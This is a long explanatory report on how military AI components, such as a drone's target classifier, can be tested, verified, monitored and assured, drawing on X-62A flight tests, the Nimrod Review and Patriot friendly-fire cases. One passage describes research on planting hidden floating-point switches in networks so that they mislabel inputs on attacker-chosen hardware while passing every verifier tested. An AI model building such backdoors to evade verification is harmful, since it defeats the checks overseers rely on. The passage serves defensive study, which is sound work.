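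Engineers can deal with this by counting only the pictures that the classifier gets right. They might report that it is both correct and provably robust on 900 of 1,000 test photographs. The proof covers only those 900 photographs and images very close to them, and the next frame from the drone will not be one of these. Even if it shows the same lorry a second later, the edges will have moved by a pixel or more, changing the brightness there by much more than the 2 levels the proof allows. The 90 per cent figure is a good estimate for new pictures only if they come from the same mix as the test set, so it has the same limits as any other estimate based on a sample.

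Researchers have recognised this for years. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) acknowledges that the real aim is to cover all "reasonable" inputs, and that the researchers settled for the surroundings of test pictures because they could not define "reasonable". Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the problem and found that the regions verifiers can handle are too small to include other pictures from the test set.

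A limit on how much each pixel may change can describe sensor noise or a slight change of exposure, but no useful classifier could be robust to every change within a limit large enough to include heavy snow. Snow on a dark bonnet can change a pixel's brightness by 150 levels or more, and so can a camouflage net. Even a limit of 128 levels is too large, because a plain mid-grey picture is within 128 levels of every photograph, including those of lorries and tanks. A network that was robust within that limit would have to classify the grey picture as both "lorry" and "armoured vehicle", which is impossible.

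Robustness proofs have some value for the drone. An enemy who can alter its video feed slightly might search for a change that no analyst would notice but that makes the network classify a tank as a lorry. A proof rules out such a change for the pictures it covers, whereas a failed search would show only that one attacker did not find one.

### Proofs about real numbers and calculations on chips

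Most verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact real numbers. The drone's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, so it rounds after almost every step. The result can therefore depend on the order of the steps. In the common double-precision format,

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In the first line, 2⁵³ + 1 needs one more digit than the format can hold, so the 1 disappears. Graphics processors split long sums among many small units, and the order of the additions can differ between chips or even between runs.

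Szász and colleagues turned this into an attack by building such sums into networks as hidden switches, which give one value on some hardware or software and another elsewhere. The ideal network behaves well, and so does the real one in most environments, but it can give wrong labels in the environment the attacker has chosen. All the verifiers they tested failed to detect the switches. Calculating more precisely during the proof would not help, because the proof would still be about the ideal network and not the one on the drone.

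How much this matters depends on who supplied the network. In an honest supplier's network, rounding errors are usually tiny and change the label only when two scores are almost equal. Engineers could allow for them by proving that "lorry" scores higher than every other label by a clear margin. But a margin offers little protection against a supplier, or a spy at the supplier, who plants a switch. Armed forces that buy networks from outside suppliers have to take that possibility seriously.

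Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic, which lets engineers limit the rounding error, as a possible solution. Another is to verify the program that will actually run on the drone, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that existing software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

### Better specifications for perception

Researchers who defend this work reply that local robustness is only the easiest property to write down, and that the methods can prove more useful ones. They are clearly right about networks whose inputs are physical quantities. For ACAS Xu, engineers could write requirements in terms of distances and angles, and the inputs covered whole regions of the sky. The 2026 competition also included 12 safety problems for control systems in which X was the system's full range of possible states, and three verifiers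 solved all 12. Armed forces could ask for such proofs for a small network that controls a drone's flight.

Functional requirements are harder to write for images. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) acknowledges that writing them is "often impractical—if not impossible" and calls for more expressive specification languages. The competition adopted such a language in 2026, which lets engineers state properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network.

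One use for this is proving global robustness, which requires that any two similar inputs produce similar outputs. A proof would cover pictures that nobody has seen yet. In 2017 Katz and colleagues could prove it only for small networks, because the verifier has to analyse two copies of the network at once and can't restrict the search to a small region. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies the splitting method to this problem. But a globally robust classifier can still misclassify a snow-covered lorry, because snowy and clean lorries are not similar inputs.

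Geng and colleagues proposed to define X by what happens inside the network. They recorded which neurons tend to be on for pictures of a handwritten 7, for example, and then tried to prove that every input with the same pattern gets the label "7". The regions defined this way were much larger than earlier ones and covered 84 per cent of a standard set of digits. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) develops the idea further. The weakness is that the network itself determines which pictures fit the pattern. If it has learned to treat snow-covered lorries as tanks, they may share the pattern for tanks, and the proof will succeed despite the error.

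The most promising approach uses a second network to describe the world. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains how to train a generator, a network that produces pictures, to imitate a real change in conditions, and then make the generator part of the specification. For the drone, the generator would take a photograph of a lorry and three numbers (snow depth, sun height and viewing angle) and draw the lorry in those conditions. Engineers would join the generator to the classifier and try to prove that the output is never "armoured vehicle" for any snow depth from 0 to 30 centimetres and any sun height and viewing angle in the chosen ranges. X would then have three dimensions that a commander could understand, instead of 10,000.

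Verifiers can already do this on a modest scale. One set of 72 competition problems used a generator that slants handwritten digits, and six verifiers solved all 72. In another set, a generator draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead at a given distance, and the verifier must show that a network estimates that distance correctly from the picture. The winner solved 20 of these 21 problems, with networks of up to 68 million parameters, but each problem covered only a small range of distances and surroundings.

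A proof of this kind covers every combination of conditions within its ranges, including those between the settings testers tried, which no designed experiment can do. But it applies only to the snow the generator produces, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* notes that the guarantee is only as good as the generator. Engineers would have to check the generator against real flights, as they would any simulator. If they knew nothing else about it, 30 matching flights would still leave room for an error rate of 9.5 per cent. Lowering that rate would take many more flights, but engineers could use them all to check the generator, since the proof would already have covered every combination of snow, sun and angle.

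## What can be done when a learned component cannot be verified?

Neither tests nor proofs can fully verify the drone's classifier. Armed forces that still want to use learned components have two main options. The first is run-time assurance, a design in which a simple, verified monitor watches an unverified component and hands control to a verified backup when the system nears a limit. This limits the damage a faulty component can do. The second is an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in stated conditions. It helps an official decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

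### A monitor, a backup and a switch

Suppose engineers train a neural network to fly the armed drone fast and low between hills. The network flies better than the old autopilot, but nobody can prove that it will never fly the drone into the ground. The engineers therefore keep the old autopilot, whose software they have verified, as a backup. They add a switch and a monitor, a short program that reads the drone's altitude and rate of descent many times a second and controls the switch. The network flies the drone until the readings show it getting too close to a minimum altitude. Then the old autopilot takes over and climbs.

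Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed this design in the 1990s and called it Simplex. Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software used sophisticated new control laws and whose backup used simpler ones from the older 747. ASTM International, a standards body, published F3269, a standard practice for such designs, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Developers who follow it build the monitor, the switch and the backup as rigorously as the danger requires, and can then apply less strict requirements to the complex component.

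The hardest part to get right is the switching rule. If the monitor waits until the drone reaches the altitude floor, the backup will take over too late, because a diving aircraft needs room to pull out. Suppose the drone is descending at 100 metres per second, the backup can slow the descent by 30 metres per second every second, and half a second passes before the recovery begins. The drone will lose this much height:

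100 × 0.5 + 100² / (2 × 30) ≈ 50 + 167 = 217 metres

The backup must take control about 217 metres above the floor. At half the rate of descent it would need only 67 metres, so the monitor has to recalculate the handover point constantly.

This calculation doesn't depend on the network's parameters, so the engineers could retrain the network every night and the drone would still stay above the floor. But the calculation does depend on the altimeter and on the strength of the recovery. If ice on the wings cut the recovery from 30 to 20 metres per second squared, the drone would need 300 metres and would sink 83 metres below the floor. Engineers can allow for this by planning for the weakest recovery they expect, but the system would then take control from the network more often.

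### Trying it on a fighter

F-16 fighters already carry a safeguard of this kind for human pilots. It predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a gentler version that shares control instead of seizing it. Several times a second, a computer would work out what would happen if the backup took over now. Let h be the smallest clearance from any limit along that predicted path. The computer then blends the two sets of commands:

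command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

λ = e^(−βh), or 1 if h is zero or less

Engineers choose β, which sets how early the backup intervenes. If h is in metres and β is 0.02, the backup has about 2 per cent of the control when the predicted clearance is 200 metres, 37 per cent at 50 metres, and 100 per cent at zero. Singletary and colleagues show that the aircraft will then never cross the limit, as long as their model of its motion is right and the backup manoeuvre ends in a state the aircraft can hold safely.

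In September 2024 the team tested the method on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. A human pilot flew the aircraft and tried to break limits on altitude, position and g-force. The team completed all 14 planned tests in five flights. When the pilot pushed towards a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, the aircraft stayed between them. However, it exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than those in the model. The model also represented the aircraft as a single point and left out wind.

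These overshoots were harmless, but they show that the guarantee is a proof about a model and holds for the aircraft only to the extent that the model is accurate. Even if all 14 tests had tried the same limit, the failure rate could still be as high as 19 per cent. The lead researcher also runs 3Laws, a company that develops this type of safety technology, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

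The flights did not include a learned pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation in which a neural network flew an X-62A towards another aircraft and run-time assurance supplied the evasive manoeuvre.

### Learned pilots on the X-62A

Learned programs have also piloted the real aircraft, with other safeguards. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, reports 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, in which these programs, called AI agents, fought simulated opponents. Some agents came from the laboratory and others from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme. An official credited the X-62A's "safety trip system" with letting engineers fly an agent, update it with the new data and fly it again within hours.

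Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Combat Evolution team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). In September 2023 the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) calls these the first such tests in the air. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart.

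Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and could disengage the AI at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights. DARPA also said the AI broke none of the training rules that protect pilots in mock combat. *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that officials would not tell Defense News how often the AI had won. The programme manager said the purpose was to show that such agents can be tested safely.

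The flights are good evidence for that narrower claim. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Pentagon summary saying that the team worked "in advance of formal verification methods for AI-based autonomy". The team flew an unverified network at close quarters with another crewed aircraft, and nobody was hurt. James Valpiani, then commandant of the Test Pilot School, told The Debrief that the X-62A's safety features had allowed his team to take "elevated technical risk".

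The flights provide much less evidence of how reliable the agents were. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* concluded from the absence of rule violations that the AI flew as safely as a human pilot, but 21 flights cannot establish that, especially when the software kept changing between them. The number of times a safeguard had to stop an agent would be more useful, but AFRL and Kohler don't give it, and Kohler's statement about the safety pilots covers only the dogfights. An uncrewed drone will have no safety pilot, so its monitor would have to stop the agent on its own.

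The Air Force has since run harder tests. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A's trials had lacked real sensors and uncooperative opponents, among other things. In April 2026 the aircraft made 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights using live data from an infrared sensor (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). A parallel programme tested improved safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*).

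In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch the AI on and off. The next programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, will use these aircraft for combat beyond visual range and with several aircraft. Valpiani, who had become a DARPA programme manager, said "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

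### What a monitor can check

These safeguards all protect the aircraft and the people near it. The armed drone also needs a safeguard against attacking the wrong vehicle. This is much harder to build, because a monitor can enforce a rule only if it can check compliance without relying on the component it monitors.

| Rule for the armed drone | What the monitor needs | Can it check without the classifier? |
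|---|---|---|
| Stay above the altitude floor | An altimeter | Yes |
| Stay inside the approved area | A satellite position and a map | Yes |
| Do not fire after the mission's time limit | A clock | Yes |
| Do not fire within 500 metres of a hospital | The aiming point and a list of hospitals | Yes, but only for hospitals on the list |
| Fire only at a lawful target | Knowledge of what the vehicle is and what its crew is doing | No |

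To enforce the last rule, the monitor would have to tell a tank from a snow-covered lorry, and a crew that is fighting from one that is surrendering. Nobody can write a specification for these distinctions, so nobody can write a verified program to make them. A second neural network would be as hard to verify as the first.

Rules that don't depend on the classifier are still worth enforcing. With a clock and a map, a monitor can enforce much of what Directive 3000.09 requires about the time and area of an attack. These limits would confine the classifier's mistakes to the approved area, but they wouldn't protect a civilian lorry driver inside it whom the classifier mistook for a target.

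It is also harder to choose a backup for a weapon. A diving aircraft can climb, and a drone that hunts vehicles can hold its fire, since at worst the army misses a target. But if a drone defending a base against incoming missiles holds its fire, people inside could die. No single action is always safe in base defense, so the engineers have no obvious backup to verify.

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems acknowledges that defining a safety boundary with many dimensions, and checking it in real time, is "a significant challenge", and that the monitor itself needs verification and validation. It is less careful elsewhere. It describes run-time assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomy, but also suggests that machine learning may help to detect anomalies. A monitor that relied on a learned detector would lose the design's main advantage, which is that engineers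 can verify the monitor. The guidebook also says that run-time assurance ensures ethical deployment by preventing unintended harmful actions, but this is true only of harmful actions that somebody can describe in terms the monitor can measure.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor that cannot check whether a label is right may still be able to check whether the picture looks like the ones in the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The simplest detector treats a low top score from the classifier as a sign of an unfamiliar picture. Others measure how far the values inside the network are from those that training pictures produce. As a backup, when a picture looks unfamiliar, the drone could withhold the label and send the picture to the analyst.

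Researchers usually report a detector's errors in pairs, because a stricter threshold catches more unfamiliar pictures but also rejects more familiar ones. A well-known example is in Liang, Li and Srikant's *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2018). They trained a network on small photographs of ten kinds of object and showed it photographs from a different collection. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar pictures, a simple detector also accepted 34.7 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, while their improved detector accepted 4.3 per cent.

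The drone's classifier handles ten frames a second, or 36,000 an hour. Even with a miss rate of only 4.3 per cent, a detector that rejects 5 per cent of familiar frames would make 1,800 needless rejections an hour. Many would be consecutive frames of the same vehicle, so the analyst would face fewer separate interruptions, but probably still enough to make people want to turn the detector off.

The miss rate also depends on what the unfamiliar pictures are. Detection is easiest when they look nothing like the training data, so a snow-covered lorry, which looks much like other vehicles, is harder to detect. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan studied a harder case in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), using two collections of similar small photographs. They measured how often a detector ranks an unfamiliar picture as stranger than a familiar one, where guessing would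 score 50 per cent. They raised the best score from about 85 per cent to more than 96 per cent by using a large network already trained on millions of other pictures. A force buying a detector today should expect at least that score on the same test, but it should also test the detector on pictures from its own sensors, including pictures of vehicles under snow and nets.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar pictures would miss some of the classifier's mistakes, because the classifier can misidentify a lorry in an ordinary desert picture. The detector would also reject some unfamiliar pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly, and those rejections would only waste time. The detector is most useful as a warning that the drone has left the conditions in which its test results apply. If the share of rejected frames rises from 5 to 40 per cent after the first snowfall, the commander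 has good reason to ground the drone, whatever caused any single rejection.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

By this point the army might have several kinds of evidence about the armed drone: trial results, a proof about the missile-release software, a monitor that enforces the area limit, and a detector with known error rates. None of it is enough alone, so an official needs to know whether the combined evidence is sufficient. An assurance case sets out claims about the system, the evidence people have gathered, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Its writers start with one broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it.

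For example, the army might want to use the drone over a border road in winter, in the version that fires only at vehicles an analyst has picked. The main claim might be that, in daylight and with no more than 30 centimetres of snow, the drone will attack at most 1 in 10,000 of the civilian lorries it passes. Four narrower claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A. The classifier raises a false alert for at most 1 lorry in 1,000 | 2,995 passes over lorries in winter trials, with no false alerts | The testers used the same 40 lorries throughout |
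| B. Analysts wrongly confirm at most 1 false alert in 10 | Analysts rejected all 30 false alerts in an exercise | The testers made up the alerts, and real ones may be more convincing |
| C. The drone cannot fire without a recent confirmation | A proof about the missile-release software | The radio may not behave as the proof assumes |
| **D. The border in winter resembles the trials (weakest link)** | One officer compared the trial pictures with 50 taken at the border last year | Nobody has filmed the road in fresh snow under a low sun |

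The argument is that a lorry comes under attack only if the classifier raises a false alert and an analyst then confirms it:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

Claim C rules out an attack that skips the analyst. Claim D is needed to apply the other claims to the border, because the figures in A and B come from trials. D has the weakest evidence, and if it is false, the other three provide little support for the main claim.

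Writing the argument down also shows the official what the main claim would permit. If 2,000 lorries use the road during each patrol, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 allows one mistaken attack every five patrols, which few officials would accept.

### Methods from the Pentagon and York

*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is the US department's own proposal for organising such arguments. Most of its authors worked at the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (the Chief AI office). For every system, the framework starts from a single claim that the system, when used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks for as long as it is in service.

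The process has three phases. In the first, developers describe the system, write its claims, and agree on what kinds of evidence they need and how reviewers will decide whether to accept the case. Agreeing on this before testing makes it harder to choose a convenient standard afterwards. In the second, developers assess the system, fix the problems they find, and repeat until the reviewers accept the main claim. In the third, after fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals, after major changes, and when new risks appear. Under the framework, approval depends on this continuing work.

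Kapusta and colleagues argue that a single case can catch problems that fall between specialists. Security testers may look for ordinary software flaws without trying altered images, and a safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without asking what an altered image would make the robot do. Both groups would then approve the system without having examined the danger. A case that included a claim about altered images would at least show that nobody had supplied evidence for that claim.

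However, the framework sets no required level of performance or risk, prescribes no test methods and assigns no roles. Kapusta and colleagues left these out deliberately so that programmes could use their existing standards, and they say that practical use will require more detail. Their definition of an "assured" system is more troubling. A system counts as assured when the relevant people have sufficient confidence in its main claim and have accepted the case for it. Their definition of assurance itself, as the grounds for confidence, is better, but a programme could still meet the definition of "assured" by persuading people who should have demanded stronger evidence.

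Researchers at the University of York fill in more of the detail for learned components. Hawkins and colleagues published *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS, in 2021, and the Pentagon guidebook recommends it. It divides the work into six stages, each with a template for part of the argument. Applied to the drone, they would run roughly as follows:

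1. Scope: work out what the drone's safety requires of the classifier, and where the army will use it.
2. Requirements: turn this into measurable limits, such as 1 false alert per 1,000 lorries in each kind of weather.
3. Data: show that the pictures are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. Training: explain the choice of network and how the developers trained it.
5. Verification: test the finished network against its requirements on data the developers did not use.
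6. Deployment: show that it still meets them on the drone's own computer and camera, and plan for when it fails.

The templates make it harder to leave out a step. A developer who has no snowy pictures must either collect some or write in the data stage that the set is incomplete. But the developer can't learn from AMLAS how many snowy pictures are enough, and someone in a hurry could fill in all six templates without thinking hard about any of them.

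### The Nimrod Review

This is the main criticism of assurance cases, and a British military accident shows how serious the problem can be. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft where the crew could not fight a fire.

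BAE Systems prepared a safety case for the Nimrod, which is an assurance case about safety, for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005 to find dangers of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. He found that the people involved had widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. When BAE Systems presented the work as finished, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and about 30 per cent unclassified.

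The same mistake is easy to make with a learned component. Suppose the drone's classifier has spent two years on unarmed surveillance flights without a serious complaint. A team writing an assurance case for the armed version will probably believe that the classifier is good, and will look for evidence that it is. But an analyst may have dismissed hundreds of false alerts during the unarmed flights without recording them, in which case the good record would be due more to the analyst than to the classifier.

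Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and clearer. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that people would concentrate on the dangers.

One is independent challenge, in which somebody outside the team tries to break the argument. This is sound advice, but a separate employer is not enough. The Nimrod programme had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, whose staff approved the work without properly checking it. The challenger also needs time, access to the evidence and a reason to look for faults. It would help to ask for something specific, such as a list of the ten most likely ways the drone could attack a lorry despite everything in the case. Whether the people who review military AI have the staff and authority to do this is a separate question.

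Testers can also write their doubts into the case. The Pentagon guidebook calls these doubts "defeaters" and tells testers to record each one with a counterargument or a way to reduce the risk. The last column of the drone's table does this. For claim D, the army could film the road after the next snowfall, or it could keep the drone on the ground when there is fresh snow and a low sun. If it does neither, the doubt stays in the case for the approving official to see. People can record only the doubts they think of, so this works best with a determined challenger.

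The remaining reply is to state how confident the reviewers are. Suppose they put the chance that each of the drone's claims is true at 95 per cent for A, 90 for B, 99 for C and 60 for D. The chance that all four are true cannot be higher than the lowest of these, and it cannot be lower than 100 per cent minus the sum of the doubts:

100 − (5 + 10 + 1 + 40) = 44 per cent

The argument as a whole has between a 44 and 60 per cent chance of holding. Another 10,000 passes over lorries would make claim A more certain but could not raise the overall chance above 60 per cent. The army would do better to spend the money on pictures of the border.

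These percentages are opinions, and so is any overall figure calculated from them. The guidebook lists calculating overall confidence among the method's difficulties. In *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017), Graydon and Holloway of NASA reviewed the more elaborate formulas proposed for this and showed that they can give implausible results. The simple version above is safer because its result is a weaker claim. Its main use is to bring disagreements between reviewers into the open. If one reviewer gives claim D 60 per cent and another gives it 95, the official can ask what the second reviewer knows about snow that justifies the higher figure.

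## How can the operator be tested as part of the system?

The drone's assurance case depended on people as well as machinery. Claim B was that analysts would wrongly confirm at most 1 false alert in 10. Without that check, the estimated risk to lorry drivers would have been ten times higher. Many military designs rely on a similar but unwritten claim. In the session report by Helmer and colleagues, Helmer observed that many systems are designed on the assumption that a person will correct the machine's errors, and that testers generally do not check this assumption effectively. He added that designers often overlook the opposite problem, in which a person overrules a machine that was right.

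Designers sometimes give the operator this job because they cannot work out how to automate it. Igor Cherepinsky, who directed autonomy programmes at the helicopter maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that such designers "just hand the control back" to a person, who may have no chance of success.

Testers can instead treat the machine and its operators as one system, a human-machine team, and measure how well they perform together. At the 2024 session, more than half of the audience agreed, and few disagreed, that human-centred testing means trying systems with human operators in the intended setting before use and evaluating how effective they are together. But more people rejected than accepted that it involves measuring human performance. Testers can hardly evaluate a team without measuring what its human members do, so perhaps the audience disliked grading individual soldiers.

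### Two kinds of operator error

In an example from Helmer and colleagues, a 95 per cent reliable machine whose errors people struggle to correct may do worse in practice than a 90 per cent reliable machine that works well with its operator. They give no figures for the operators, so we can suppose that the first machine's operator catches a tenth of its errors and the second machine's operator catches four fifths. We can also suppose that each decision has only two possible answers, such as "lorry" and "armoured vehicle", so that overruling a correct answer always produces a wrong one.

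| Per 1,000 decisions | 95 per cent machine | 90 per cent machine |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 50 | 100 |
| Errors the operator catches | 5 | 80 |
| Errors that remain | 45 (4.5 per cent) | 20 (2 per cent) |
| Correct answers the operator overrules | 2 of 950 | 45 of 900 |
| Wrong decisions by the team | 47 | 65 |

The 90 per cent machine is well ahead until the fifth row. Its operator catches many errors by being suspicious, but will also reject some correct answers. If the operator overrules 5 per cent of them, the team makes more wrong decisions than the other team. It stays ahead only if the operator overrules fewer than 27 (3 per cent) of the 900 correct answers.

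In general, if the machine is wrong in a share m of cases, and the operator catches a share c of its errors and overrules a share w of its correct answers, the team's error rate is

m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w

A test of the machine alone measures only m. The formula also shows when the operator does more harm than good. In the first column, the operator fixes 5 errors and adds 2, so the team does only slightly better than the machine alone. If the operator overruled 6 correct answers instead of 2, the team would do worse than the machine. Testers should therefore measure the machine alone, the operator alone, and the two together.

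They should also report c and w separately, because the two kinds of error have different consequences. With the armed drone, an analyst who approves a false alert may kill a lorry driver, while one who rejects a correct alert lets a tank escape.

Overruling a correct machine can be just as deadly in other settings. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

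### The Patriot shootdowns

The best-documented failures of a human check on an automated weapon involved Patriot, an American air-defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the 1970s, so these failures did not involve neural networks.

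Late on March 22, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for a missile that homes in on radars. The battery fired and killed both crew members, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the accident had no single cause. One contributing factor was a failure in the equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly.

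Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so that a person could check again before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this safeguard failed too. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led the Army's study of the human side of the accidents. Radar interference had created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them, but the batteries below were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor's own seeker locked onto a US Navy F-18. The two shootdowns killed three people.

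The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found three main shortcomings in the Patriot system. The equipment for telling friend from foe performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot batteries had weak links to other units and could be "very much alone". The system worked largely automatically, with operators trained to trust its software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries faced nine enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

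The same board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it engaged all nine missiles and hit at least eight. Patriot would have received an excellent score on a test that counted only intercepted missiles, even though 2 of its 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft.

Hawley concluded that the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Their training consisted largely of rote drills, and the Army judged crews ready when they could perform them correctly. In the terms used for machines, the crews passed verification because they met their specification, but failed validation because the war required them to question the system. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing likewise found that officers had become worse at keeping track of aircraft because their training had focused on ballistic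 missiles for 12 years.

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) disputes the emphasis on the Army's culture and organisation. He attributes the Patriot malfunction to a disconnect between the soldiers who used the software and the contractors who wrote it, and argues that decisions about software development were also central to the Vincennes case. The two explanations overlap, since Hawley also criticised the Pentagon's development process for leaving most serious evaluation until just before formal reviews, when it is too late to change much. Earlier trials with ordinary crews would have helped whichever explanation is right, because they might have shown the contractors that an order to get ready could launch a missile.

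Trials alone would not have been enough. Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper, and similar incidents had occurred in operational tests before the war, but the Army did not act on either. It later changed the training so that crews learned to question the system's identifications. In 2017 Hawley reported that similar errors still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script. A test in which the crew knows what is coming therefore provides little evidence about how the crew will handle a surprise.

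### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied both in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

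Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

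People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent for people who knew a little and 16 per cent for those who knew most. This pattern fits the researchers' theory that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But changing an answer is not always a mistake, and these participants had good reason to accept help because they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, when guessing would have given 2.5.

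Describing a source as extensively tested made its advice slightly more persuasive, by about 2 percentage points for AI. This matters for TEVV because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. If the army tells analysts that a classifier has passed rigorous testing, they may check its alerts less carefully, and the error rate that testers measured with more sceptical analysts will no longer apply.

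In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and had been to university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of the easier rounds, against 9.0 per cent for the public. When only rounds where the AI was wrong were counted, and after adjusting for practice scores, knowledge of AI and other differences, the cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

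Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets had volunteered, took part three years after the public, and were better at the task, scoring 77 per cent in the practice round against the public's 52 per cent. Adjusting for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation but does not rule it out.

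The cadets also reacted more strongly to the description of the source. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when it was described as "extensively tested". Kahn and colleagues see this as well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible if the description is accurate. But an undeserved test certificate could then mislead careful officers more than careless ones.

The study's result on algorithm aversion is less convincing. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 or 45 per cent of rounds. But they analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as you would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 0.44 ≈ 519). The reported rejection rate therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet already had the right answer and had nothing to change, and it probably greatly overstates how often cadets rejected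 good advice.

Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. On the drone, this would happen if the classifier missed a tank and the analyst never looked for it. An online quiz also does not reproduce the eighth hour of a quiet shift. After the shootdowns, an American general described a Patriot crew's work as almost 24 hours of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

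### Too many conditions and too few people

A classifier can process thousands of test pictures overnight, but Helmer and colleagues estimate that for most systems testers can get tens of human participants at best. The 30 false alerts in the drone's assurance case were just enough to support a limit of 1 in 10, and a limit of 1 in 100 would require about 300 false alerts.

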